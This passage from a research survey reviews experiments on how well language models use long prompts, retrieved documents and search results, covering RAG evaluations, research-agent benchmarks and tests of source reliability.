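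In a separate run, Du and colleagues had the model recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays as padding, Llama 3.1 8B recited 97% of the problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the same share as without padding. But its accuracy in answering them fell from 63% to 39%.

A model that can recite a text on request may still not use all of it to solve a problem, and essays may distract it. Du and colleagues therefore replaced the essays with blank spaces. In another version, they moved the spaces to the start, so that the evidence came directly before the question. Finally, they masked the padding, which blocked all attention to it. The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind of padding.

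| Task | Accuracy without padding | Essays | Blank spaces | Blank spaces, evidence next to the question | Masked padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 96–97% | 85 | 48 | 20 | 50 |
| School math (GSM8K) | 86–88% | 12 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63% | 24 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57% | 48 | 32 | 18 | 50 |

Masking is the most informative version because the model attends to exactly the same tokens as in the short problem, only with the question 30,000 positions further from the evidence. Neither distraction nor failure to retrieve the evidence from a crowded prompt can explain the loss. Du and colleagues connect it with earlier work suggesting that training leaves models with a positional bias. If that is right, the models handle long distances badly, which is a different weakness from reasoning badly about facts in a prompt.

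Mistral 7B, the other small model, also lost accuracy in every version at 30,000 tokens. Two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, lost much less. With 30,000 blank tokens between the evidence and the question, both still added the variables perfectly, and neither lost more than seven points on any other task. Gemini gained six points on the school math problems.

A Claude Sonnet model, however, fell from 82% to under 15% on MMLU. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, so many of its responses were probably unusable rather than badly reasoned. Du and colleagues didn't test exact recitation with the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite, so only the results for the small models show a loss despite near-perfect recall of the prompt.

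Du and colleagues also found that they could reduce the loss by having the model first copy out the relevant evidence, then answer from the copy in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essay padding, this raised Mistral's accuracy on the school math problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o had less to gain, and improved by at most four points on questions about a set of documents. The method depends on the model finding the evidence, so it wouldn't help with the drone task if the model failed to copy the clearance rule.

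Length accounts for some of the poor results on CL-bench. Most models solved about 25–35% of the tasks with texts of up to 4,000 tokens, but only 5–10% with texts of more than 32,000. The longer texts may also have had harder tasks, since Dou and colleagues didn't pad the same text to different lengths. Even with the shortest texts, the models failed at least two-thirds of the time under the strict grading, so length can't be the main explanation.

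### Losing track of the prompt while reasoning

A chain of thought adds text between the documents and the answer. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) tested whether this text makes the documents harder to use. They gave models a long list of numbered entries, each with a random string of characters. In one version of the task, the model had to find the string for a given number. In the other, it first had to solve a math problem to get the number.

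With lists of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right string 80.6% of the time when it was given the number, but only 27.1% of the time when it had to work the number out. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on, fell from 72.9% to 53.4%. Both versions of the task were harder with longer lists. At 64,000 tokens and above, Llama's accuracy was 2.2% when it had to work the number out.

Mistakes in the math explain little of this. In cases where the model had solved the problem correctly, Whitecross and Rahimi interrupted it just as it began to look up the entry. They inserted the right number and the exact beginning of the entry, so that the model only had to copy the string. Llama succeeded 40.7% of the time and Qwen3 52.5%. In one case, where the correct entry was number 2880, Qwen3 wrote the same wrong string with and without this help.

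Whitecross and Rahimi call the problem "lost in thought". They suggest that the reasoning distracts the model because it contains text related to the entry, though they did not test this separately. The extra length is an unlikely cause, since Qwen3's reasoning added only about 400 tokens to prompts that were at least ten times as long.

To fix this, they trained models to pause while reasoning and quote from the prompt. Once a model starts a quotation, the software allows only tokens that continue an exact passage from the prompt or from the model's earlier output. The training rewarded both correct answers and quotations of the right evidence. On the version of the task used to test the trained models, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 23.0% to 97.6% with short lists and from 7.5% to 86.3% with long ones. The benefit extended to prompts of 128,000 tokens, though the training examples had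 at most about 10,000.

Better access to the text did not always lead to better answers. On RULER, a set of long-prompt tests that mostly involve finding information, the trained Qwen model improved from 81.8% to 92.8%. On another benchmark's questions about long documents, it improved only from 33.2 to 35.5. A trained Llama model became slightly worse at those questions and much worse at summarizing. Whitecross and Rahimi conclude that the remaining difficulty in these tasks is more in composing an answer from the evidence than in finding it.

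These experiments qualify the earlier evidence that writing helps a model use facts from its weights. When a fact is already in a long prompt, reasoning about something else first can make the fact harder to copy. In both cases, writing out the fact shortly before using it seems to help. But Whitecross and Rahimi tested only models with seven or eight billion weights, and larger ones may be much less affected.

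### No version with the knowledge in the weights

Most of these tests can't show whether models reason better with trained-in knowledge, because they don't include a model trained on the same material. In DeR², the condition without documents measures whatever else the model knows about the subject. In CL-bench, the score without the text mainly confirms that the material is new. GPT-5.1's score of 23.7% shows that the tasks are hard for a model with the text in its prompt, but a model trained on the text might do better or worse. Fine-tuned models often couldn't reverse or combine the facts they had learned, so those results give no reason to assume that it would do better.

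EchoQA comes closest to a matched comparison because it tested models on facts already in their weights, with and without those facts in the prompt. The models did better with the facts in the prompt, but they were from 2024, and the added facts also served as hints.

CL-bench's texts could be used to compare prompted and trained-in knowledge directly. One copy of a model would have each text in its prompt, while another would train on the text and many rewordings of it, then attempt the same tasks without it. The graders should report the share of requirements each model met as well as the share of tasks it fully solved, because a single formatting error could otherwise hide a difference in reasoning. A third copy could quote the relevant passages before answering, which would separate any drop in performance caused by a long prompt from any difference between the two kinds of knowledge.

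## Controlled evaluations of retrieval-augmented generation

In a typical evaluation of RAG, researchers ask a model the same questions with and without retrieved text and compare the scores. If the model scores higher with the text, the text may have supplied a missing fact that made the question easy, or it may have helped the model work out something that no passage stated. If models only restate what they retrieve, retrieval should help with missing facts but not with reasoning.

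### The original purpose of RAG

The term "retrieval-augmented generation" (RAG) comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). RAG was meant to supply facts, because developers can't easily revise knowledge stored in a model's weights, users can't see where an answer came from, and models sometimes invent things. Lewis and colleagues intended it for "knowledge-intensive" tasks, which people couldn't reasonably do without consulting a source.

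Their system joined BART, a model with 400 million weights, to an index of 21 million short passages from Wikipedia. For a question *x*, it found the best-matching passages *z* and estimated the probability of an answer *y* as

*P*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *P*(*z* | *x*) *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

where *P*(*z* | *x*) depends on how well the passage matches the question. For each term of the sum, BART read the question with a single passage. It never read two passages together, so it had little chance to draw a conclusion from both. Developers now usually put all the passages in one prompt.

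The system gave the expected answer to 44.5% of the Natural Questions, compared with 34.5% for a closed-book model with 11 billion weights. It was still right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer, so it did more than copy. On a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, which takes some inference, it scored 72.5%, compared with 64.0% for BART alone.

### Better prediction without better reasoning

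A nearest-neighbour language model also retrieves text, but never puts it in the prompt. Developers first run a large collection of text through the model. At each position they save the hidden state and the token that came next. When the model later has to predict a token, the software finds the saved states closest to the current one and turns the tokens that followed them into a second prediction. It then mixes the two:

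*P*(*w*) = λ *P*ₙₑᵢ₉ₕᵦₒᵤᵣₛ(*w*) + (1 − λ) *P*ₘₒ𝒹ₑₗ(*w*)

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2025), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested this on three models with seven or eight billion weights, setting λ between 0.1 and 0.3. They used one collection of Wikipedia text, news and reviews, and another of math textbooks. Each collection improved predictions of similar text. For example, the textbook collection lowered Llama 2's perplexity (a measure of its uncertainty about the next word) on math textbooks from 7.90 to 7.23.

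Reasoning showed no similar improvement. Llama 2's accuracy on the GSM8K school math problems fell from 14.8% to 13.5% with the textbooks and to 12.1% with the general collection. On the other reasoning tests, most changes were small losses and a few were gains.

Retrieval can raise the probability of a wrong word more than that of the right one. One question was which two rivers meet in the town where Copsi, an earl of Northumbria, went to live. The answer is the Ouse and the Foss, which meet in York. The search found a passage about York, but also one about a publisher called Two Rivers Press, which "was founded" in Reading. After retrieval, the model's probability for "Ouse" rose from 0.02 to 0.03, while its probability for "founded" rose from 0.01 to 0.08.

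Geng and colleagues also added the test questions and their answers to the collection. This doubled Llama 3's accuracy on Natural Questions, but only to 46.4%. The retrieved neighbours carried at most 30% of the weight, so the model's own prediction could still outweigh them.

The experiment shows that a model can get better at predicting text without getting better at reasoning. It is weak evidence about ordinary RAG because the model never received the retrieved text as input. The retrieved neighbours could only make particular next tokens more likely, so they could help the model do little more than restate text.

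### Documents and hard exams

By 2025, many researchers believed that ordinary RAG didn't help with reasoning either. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) suspected that the problem was the collections being searched, since most studies had used only Wikipedia. They built CompactDS, a collection of 380 billion words from filtered web pages, educational texts, math, academic papers, books, code and forums. A fast search over compressed data picks out up to 1,000 passages, and a more precise model chooses the best few for the prompt.

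The table shows the accuracy of two Llama models with and without ten retrieved passages. MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, MATH consists of competition problems, and AGI Eval uses questions from exams such as the SAT and LSAT. GPQA has graduate-level science questions that are meant to be hard even with web access.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, closed-book | Llama 3.1 8B, with passages | Llama 3.3 70B, closed-book | Llama 3.3 70B, with passages |
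|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 39.8% | 53.1% | 57.8% | 65.4% |
| MATH | 46.9% | 55.9% | 72.3% | 77.0% |
| AGI Eval | 56.2% | 58.9% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| GPQA physics | 26.7% | 29.4% | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| GPQA biology | 47.4% | 47.4% | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| GPQA chemistry | 25.7% | 29.0% | 50.8% | 45.4% |

These gains are large, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from supplying facts the model lacked. MMLU Pro covers subjects from business to physics, and many of its questions need both knowledge and reasoning. MATH is better evidence on this question, since competition problems depend less on obscure facts. Scores on MATH depended heavily on which text was retrieved. With three retrieved passages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.7% using the math collection alone but 45.9% using the educational texts alone, slightly below its closed-book score. The version of Wikipedia that most RAG studies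 had used raised the average over all the tests by less than one point.

Some passages may have contained the test questions. Lyu and colleagues removed paragraphs from CompactDS if more than 70% of their 13-word sequences matched those of a test question. A long paragraph that quoted a question and then solved it could have passed this filter. When they used Google Search instead, they removed any paragraph that shared even one such sequence with the question, which lowered the MMLU Pro score from 46.4% to 42.8%. The looser filter may explain part of the gains from CompactDS and part of its lead over Google.

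They also estimated how much accuracy might improve with better passages. From the top 100 passages, they chose the three that most increased the probability of the correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 63.1% on MMLU Pro, more than the 70B model scored without documents. But this method requires knowing the answer, and it can favour passages that push the model towards the right option by accident.

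### Retrieving a method instead of a fact

A math passage can help by showing how to solve a problem. Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, tested this by retrieving thinking traces, the long reasoning a model writes before its answer. They collected traces from an earlier Gemini model for 59,000 problems, about 90% of them in math. For each test question, they put the three closest matches in the prompt and told the model to use any helpful strategies. They also had a small model rewrite the traces in three shorter forms, which gave the steps, the central idea or the likely mistakes.

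The table shows accuracy on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 2025 and 2026.

| Retrieved text | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.3% | 53.3% |
| Random passages | 86.7% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| CompactDS | 88.3% | 80.0% | 58.3% |
| Web search | 83.3% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Final outputs for similar problems | 81.7% | 83.3% | 68.3% |
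| Excerpts from thinking traces | 91.7% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Traces rewritten as a central idea | 88.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

This is good evidence that models do more than restate what they retrieve. The traces solved other problems, so copying their answers would not have helped, and the models had to apply a method to a new case. Most of the AIME problems were published after those in the collection, and Arabzadeh and colleagues removed close matches to the test questions. Seeing only the finished answers to similar problems helped less, which suggests that the reasoning itself was also useful.

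The size of the benefit is less certain. GPT-5's improvement with excerpts amounts to three problems out of 60. On GPQA and a programming test, excerpts raised scores by at most 3.5 points. Some of the gain may also have come from responses finishing within the limit of about 16,000 tokens. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke off before reaching an answer in all eight attempts without retrieval, then solved it in seven of eight attempts with a list of likely mistakes in its prompt.

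In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to break a public collection of traces into 32 million smaller parts, each pairing a question that arises while solving a problem with a short procedure for answering it. At the start of its reasoning, the tested model writes a search query for what it needs, and the software inserts a matching procedure as a hint. The system tries several procedures and keeps the attempts with the shortest reasoning, which are more often correct.

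They tested three reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on six sets of problems in math, science and programming. Average accuracy was 50.0% without retrieval, 43.7% with documents from CompactDS, 51.1% with documents from Google and 58.0% with the procedures. Keeping only the shortest attempts, without retrieval, gave 53.3%, so this selection accounts for about two-fifths of the gain from 50.0% to 58.0%.

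Wu and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the same families. Documents from CompactDS helped the chat models modestly, but often did little for the reasoning models or made them worse. Wu and colleagues think that on hard problems the reasoning models needed guidance on what to do next more than they needed facts. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' argument about intermediate results.

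The evidence on reasoning models conflicts, however. Lyu and colleagues found that CompactDS raised the accuracy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, from 58.1% to 63.1% on a selection of GPQA questions. On the same selection, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 60.2%. The two teams used different search models and different language models, so the cause of the conflict is unclear.

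Some descriptions of a method can lower a model's scores. Summaries of whole traces lowered Qwen3-32B's average from 63.4% to 53.9%, and a small library of general problem-solving templates lowered it to 54.6%. In Arabzadeh and colleagues' tests, traces written by GPT-OSS-120B lowered GPT-5's GPQA score from 83.8% to 52.0%, although Gemini's traces for the same problems raised it slightly. A retrieved method seems to help when it is well written and fits the step the model is working on.

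### Missing evidence and unused evidence

When a model answers wrongly with documents in its prompt, the documents may have lacked the necessary information, or the model may have failed to use it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate these cases in *Sufficient Context*. They call a context sufficient if it supports a definite, plausible answer to the question. That answer doesn't have to be correct, so researchers can apply the test without knowing the correct answer.

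A passage can be relevant to a question but insufficient to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what the error means and how mistyped addresses cause it is relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory.

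Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate whether contexts were sufficient. Its ratings matched human judgments on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They used these ratings to divide the results of four models, which could reason in writing. The table covers MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions with 20 passages each, and HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia for which they retrieved five passages each.

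| Model | MuSiQue, sufficient | MuSiQue, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.4% | 49.5% | 67.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.4% | 61.4% | 71.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 40.4% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 23.3% | 10.1% | 64.1% | 37.9% |

More than half of the MuSiQue contexts didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so missing information may explain many errors that look like poor reasoning. But the models also made mistakes when the context was sufficient. Sometimes they failed to combine facts or do the arithmetic, and in other cases the passage contradicted the expected answer. Joren and colleagues often couldn't find the cause of these mistakes.

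Gemma's results suggest that the amount of text affects smaller models more. Gemma came close to the larger models on HotpotQA but did very badly on MuSiQue, and Joren and colleagues attribute the difference to HotpotQA's shorter contexts.

Models sometimes answered correctly even when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers were guesses, and others the models already knew. But models also correctly answered some questions that they had got wrong without documents. One question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The passages listed the film's actresses but not the role, so a model had to find the actress in the text and recall what she had played. Models can evidently combine retrieved and trained-in knowledge sometimes, although the EchoQA experiments found that they were poor at it.

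Insufficient text also led models to answer when they should have declined. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. Yeh and Li saw the opposite in a later Gemma model, which often declined when given a distracting document. Whether retrieval has this effect therefore probably depends on the model and its instructions.

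Google has since built a sufficiency check into a commercial product. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system that identifies what is missing and searches again. One question was which of the two most watched television finales was longer, and by how much. The system found the programmes, *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers*, then searched again for their running times. It answered 90.1% of 824 such questions correctly. The difficulty in this example was finding the facts, since the only reasoning left was to subtract 98 minutes from 150.

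### Small models with the answer in front of them

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models fail to use retrieved text. Pandey first tested four models, with 360 million to seven billion weights, on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA without giving them any documents. Questions a model answered correctly counted as known to that model, and the rest as unknown. Pandey then repeated the questions, adding either ordinary search results or a passage that contained the answer.

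The table shows how often the three larger models gave the expected answer, for the 756 questions with such a passage in the collection.

| Questions and retrieved text | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, ordinary search | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown, passage with the answer | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known, ordinary search | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Known, passage with the answer | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

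Even with the answer in the prompt, the models failed on at least 85% of the questions they had not known the answer to, and got at least 42% of the questions they had previously answered correctly wrong. The smallest model answered no questions correctly with documents, but it had known only 11 answers to begin with. The accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which Pandey tested only with ordinary searches on 200 questions, fell from 24.0% to 17.5%.

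Most errors by the seven-billion-parameter model had no clear relation to the passage, and in another 24% it declined to answer. These models mostly failed at the simpler task of finding the answer in their documents, so they were not restating them.

However, the rates are probably too pessimistic. A passage qualified if it contained the expected answer anywhere, so one that mentioned "Denmark" for an unrelated reason would count. The collection held only about 2% of Wikipedia. Although it had a qualifying passage for 75.6% of the questions, the better of two standard searches found one among its top 20 results only 22.9% of the time. Many of the passages may therefore have had little to do with the question. Excluding the lowest-scoring 15% hardly changed the results, but if unsuitable passages were common, many would have remained.

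The scoring was also strict, counting "between 1887 and 1889" as wrong when the expected answer was "1889". Accepting longer answers raises the seven-billion-weight model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. Pandey also compressed the weights of the four main models, which may have made them less capable.

Other tests show that models of this size can benefit from retrieval. Joren and colleagues, who used a language model to grade the answers, found that retrieval raised a seven-billion-weight Mistral model's HotpotQA score from 32% to 46.6%. Arabzadeh and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH from 45.9% to 53.5% by retrieving traces rewritten as short lists of steps. Unedited excerpts raised it to only 48.1%, so a small model may need shorter text that is easier to apply.

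### When the model already knows the answer

Pandey's division into known and unknown questions helps explain why retrieval can raise one model's score and lower another's. Let *k* be the share of questions that the model can answer without documents, *g* the share of the others that it gains with them, and *l* the share of known answers that it loses. The change in accuracy is

(1 − *k*)*g* − *kl*

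Without retrieval, the seven-billion-parameter model answered 18.5% of the questions correctly (*k*). With an ordinary search, it correctly answered 8.0% of the questions it had previously missed but got 51.2% of those it had previously answered correctly wrong, so overall accuracy fell by 3.0 percentage points. When it was given passages that contained the answers, accuracy rose by 4.2 points compared with no retrieval.

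A larger model usually knows more, so retrieved documents can fix fewer of its answers and spoil more. But it may also use the documents better. In Pandey's tests, documents helped the larger models answer more of the questions they couldn't answer alone, and made them miss fewer of the ones they could. Because these two effects oppose each other, retrieval doesn't necessarily become more useful as models grow. Across all of Lyu and colleagues' tests, CompactDS raised the average score by 6.8 points for the 8B Llama and 2.4 for the 70B model, which lost more than five points on GPQA chemistry.

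For reasoning problems, a model that can work out the answer also counts as knowing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash had much more room to improve on AIME than GPT-5 and gained much more from the traces.

A system could avoid some of the losses by searching only when the model is likely to need help. Searching first and then telling the model to use the passages only if they helped didn't work for Pandey's three-billion-weight model. It answered 12.5% of 200 questions correctly with that instruction, compared with 19.5% when it had no passages.

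## Search assistants and research agents in use

A research agent is a language model that plans a search, opens web pages over many rounds and writes a long report with citations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer one, usually called "deep research". If models mostly restate what they retrieve, these reports should cover a subject well but analyse it poorly. Several benchmarks score coverage and analysis separately.

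### Scores for coverage and analysis

*DeepResearch Bench* has 100 tasks written by experts in 22 fields. A judge model scores each report for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, then scores a reference report in the same way. The final figure is

100 × *S*ᵣₑₚₒᵣₜ / (*S*ᵣₑₚₒᵣₜ + *S*ᵣₑ𝒻ₑᵣₑₙ𝒸ₑ)

so a score of 50 means that the report is as good as the reference, which Gemini's research agent wrote in April 2025.

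*DeepResearch Bench II* (2026) checks reports against 9,430 yes-or-no criteria drawn from articles by experts. Its 132 tasks have separate criteria for information recall, analysis and presentation. *ResearchRubrics* uses criteria that experts wrote for each prompt, including whether the report does what the prompt explicitly asks and whether it combines information from its sources.

The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat team, September 2026) compares the team's agent with agents from Google (running Gemini 3.7 Flash), OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 5). The table gives scores out of 100 on two of these benchmarks and on a private one the team built.

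| Agent | DeepResearch Bench II: recall | DeepResearch Bench II: analysis | ResearchRubrics: explicit requests | ResearchRubrics: synthesis | Private test: content | Private test: analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 41.8 | 51.3 | 76.4 | 60.4 | 71.7 | 18.6 |
| ChatGPT | 42.0 | 52.3 | 83.6 | 69.1 | 87.1 | 66.6 |
| Claude | 44.4 | 51.2 | 79.6 | 70.3 | 80.8 | 44.1 |
| LongCat | 46.4 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 78.9 | 87.1 | 70.7 |

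Every agent scored higher on analysis than on recall on DeepResearch Bench II, but lower on analysis than on coverage on the other two benchmarks. The criteria probably explain much of this conflict, because they make coverage look harder on DeepResearch Bench II than on ResearchRubrics. A recall criterion in DeepResearch Bench II requires a particular fact from one expert's article, which a good report on the same subject might leave out. In ResearchRubrics, agents learn what to include from explicit requests.

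The original DeepResearch Bench can't show how deeply agents reason with what they retrieve, because it scores reports relative to the 2025 reference. All four agents scored about the same for insight as for comprehensiveness, but a shallow report would still get 50 for insight if the reference was equally shallow.

These scores also don't show where an analysis came from. An agent can meet a criterion for analysis by restating a conclusion from a web page, whereas the documents in DeR² never contained the answer. A high analysis score is therefore weak evidence that the agent reasoned for itself.

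### What agents miss and leave out

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures the breadth and depth of agents' reports with 144 tasks based on networks of linked Wikipedia articles. Breadth is how well a report covers the main branches of a subject, and depth is how far it follows chains of related facts within them. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 53.1% for breadth and 61.9% for depth, and all 16 agents scored higher on depth than on breadth. But the depth score gives extra weight to the chains a report covers best. Every item is also a relationship that Wikipedia already documents, so a report can score well on depth without making any new inferences.

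Huang and colleagues also found that 47.0% of the items fully covered by the retrieved material were not fully covered in the report. The reports are therefore incomplete even as summaries of what the agents retrieved, although not every omission is a mistake, because the agents weren't given the list of items and had to choose what mattered.

Other tests gave similar results. *DeepSynth-Eval* (2026) restricted commercial agents to a fixed list of sources, but the agents did not consistently use all of the sources. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven agents found only 20.9% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic. Some reports may therefore seem shallow because the agent never found the material needed for a deeper one.

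*MiroEval* (2026) addresses the common complaint about these reports more directly, by scoring coverage, insight and specificity separately. Nearly every system scored lowest on specificity. OpenAI's agent, for example, scored 78.2 for coverage and 69.1 for specificity. A report can mention all the right topics but lack the detail a reader needs to draw conclusions from them.

### Conflicting and unhelpful search results

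In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. The larger set, Seal-Hard, has 254 questions, including the 111 in Seal-0. Pham and colleagues chose the Seal-0 questions because several ordinary chat models failed them in every one of 10 to 15 attempts, so those models' scores of zero on Seal-0 only reflect this selection.

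When Pham and colleagues put search results in DeepSeek-R1's prompt, its accuracy on Seal-Hard fell from 22.4% to 11.0%. The loss came from questions whose answers had last changed before 2024, on which accuracy fell from 35.6% to 14.8%. On questions about 2025, accuracy rose from zero to 5.4%. The search results supplied a few facts the model lacked, but they caused it to miss more questions that it could answer correctly without them, much as in Pandey's tests of small models.

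Pham and colleagues tested GPT-5 after releasing the questions, and it handled search much better. With search, its accuracy rose from 15.3% to 43.2% on Seal-0 and from 37.8% to 63.8% on Seal-Hard. They warn that GPT-5 may have seen the questions in training or found them online. The model was also not the only difference between the two tests, since GPT-5 used ChatGPT's built-in search and DeepSeek-R1 received a fixed set of results.

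Unhelpful results tended to be slightly worse than conflicting ones. With search, o3 answered 30.0% of the questions whose results were unhelpful and 34.7% of those whose results conflicted.

Pham and colleagues also gave models only the documents that supported the right answer, to separate reasoning from retrieval. GPT-4.1 then answered 48.0% of the Seal-Hard questions correctly, compared with 20.5% using search, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 49.2%. So finding the right page was a large part of the difficulty, but the models still failed on about half the questions when they had it. Some questions require counting or reading a chart, and converting pages to text may sometimes have lost the information needed to answer them.

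People found the questions hard too. Five researchers answered a sample of 50 questions, with up to 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8% with open search, and 50.4% when they had the right page along with four misleading ones. The best of the five scored 64.0% with open search, and o3 scored 28.0%.

On ordinary news questions, search assistants do far better. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a February 2026 study by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, in which four of six models correctly answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions about that day's news. Errors most often came from failing to retrieve the right article. But when a question contained a false detail and the correct answer was that there was not enough information, GPT-5 chose it only 19% of the time, close to chance with six options, while Grok 4 did so 70% of the time. An assistant can evidently be good at finding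 facts but fail to notice that they contradict the question.

### Knowing that a source is unreliable

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models discount bad sources. They invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, then had GPT-4o write about them in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. They gave each document a web address and instructed the model being tested to disregard untrustworthy sources.

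In one task, the only relevant document was unreliable, so the model should have declined to answer. Every model answered more than 35% of the time, and most almost always answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. In another task, the prompt also contained a reliable document with a slightly different figure. The models did much better on this task, especially those that reasoned before answering. A third task asked for a factual summary, and again no model consistently left out claims from the unreliable source.

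When asked directly, all the models could say which sources were more trustworthy, so they had the relevant knowledge in their weights. But they often didn't apply it to the document in front of them, and restated claims they had reason to doubt, despite being told not to rely on them. The EchoQA experiments found a similar weakness when models had to combine a supplied fact with a stored one.

This is good evidence that models from 2025 and earlier copied uncritically. Larger models in the same family were not reliably better, but reasoning models were, so current models may do better. Nobody seems to have published newer scores.

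### A disclosure that doesn't change the judgment

Using a fact means more than being able to repeat it. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, tested whether risks disclosed in company reports affect a model's investment judgments. For each of 12 American companies, they wrote a paragraph disclosing a specific risk, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They inserted it into a condensed annual report and compared the model's judgment with its average judgment when one of five neutral paragraphs stood in the same place:

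Use(*l*) = Decision(*T*, *l*) − ⅕ Σ Decision(*Nₘ*, *l*)

Here *T* is the report with the risk, *N*₁ to *N*₅ are the neutral versions and *l* is the length of the prompt. Liu and Liu lengthened the prompt by adding accounting and legal text unrelated to the company. In a separate run, they asked the model what the report said about the risk.

For most models, Liu and Liu measured the judgment as the probability of recommending "sell" rather than "buy", read directly from the model's output probabilities. They instead asked the commercial model Qwen3.8 Max for the probability that the company would default within a year. The table shows how many percentage points the disclosure added to these probabilities.

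| Model | Judgment | 2,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B (pretrained only) | Sell | +3.2 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Sell | +10.5 | +3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sell | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Default | +6.1 | +3.2 |

At 128,000 tokens, the disclosure affected the 9B model no more than an irrelevant paragraph did, yet the model could still report the disclosure's contents for all 12 companies. The gap between its responses to the mildest and most severe versions of a risk also shrank from 23 percentage points to 4, although it still ranked most pairs correctly. The decline for Qwen3.8 Max could be due to chance.

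Liu and Liu repeated the test with real disclosures from 20 companies. Removing the disclosure from a short excerpt lowered the largest open model's probability of selling by 3.7 points on average, though the confidence interval just included zero. Removing it from the complete filing made no difference, even though the model could retrieve the information in all 20 cases. The 9B model didn't respond to these disclosures even in short excerpts.

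Experiments on the 9B model's internals suggest that it encoded the risk equally well at every length. The model carries information forward through attention and a fixed-size running summary. Replacing the summary with one from a report without the disclosure removed about two-thirds of the effect, and blocking all attention to the disclosure removed nearly half. Liu and Liu think competing text weakens both routes, but that a question naming the risk can still direct attention to it.

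Changing the procedure made a large difference. When the 9B model answered a question about the risk and then decided with that answer in view, the disclosure added 8.5 points at 128,000 tokens. A word-for-word copy of the paragraph in the same position added only 1.3 points, which was within the noise. When the model decided from its own general notes on the filing, the disclosure's effect disappeared even at 2,000 tokens, because the notes left out the risk.

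These results are the clearest evidence that a model can restate a fact on request without using it in a judgment. No model was trained on the disclosures, so the results don't show that a fact in the weights would have had more influence. The same models did respond to the constructed disclosures in short prompts, so their failure to use the facts here seems to come from the amount of text, as in the padding experiments, rather than from the facts being in the prompt.

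It is also unclear how much a disclosure should matter. The question about the risk indicates what the model should consider important, and 8.5 points could be an overreaction. Letting Qwen3.8 Max reason at length reduced the effect at 2,000 tokens from 5.5 points to between 0.7 and 1.9. Liu and Liu treat this as a failure to restore the disclosure's influence, but giving one paragraph little weight may have been reasonable.

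### Other reasons for a report to read like a summary

A report can also stay close to its sources because the user wanted a summary. *Analytical Search* (2026) describes deep research systems as tools for broad background reports and literature-style syntheses, which people usually judge by usefulness, coverage and readability.

Citations create a further pressure. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) checks a report's claims against the report's sources, including claims that have no citation of their own. In one example, a report cites a source for the efficiency of new solar cells, then infers that solar farms will need less land. The method checks this inference against that source and marks it as unsupported unless the source backs it. The training-incentive explanation requires this kind of grading, although *DEER* also scores the quality of a report's reasoning separately.

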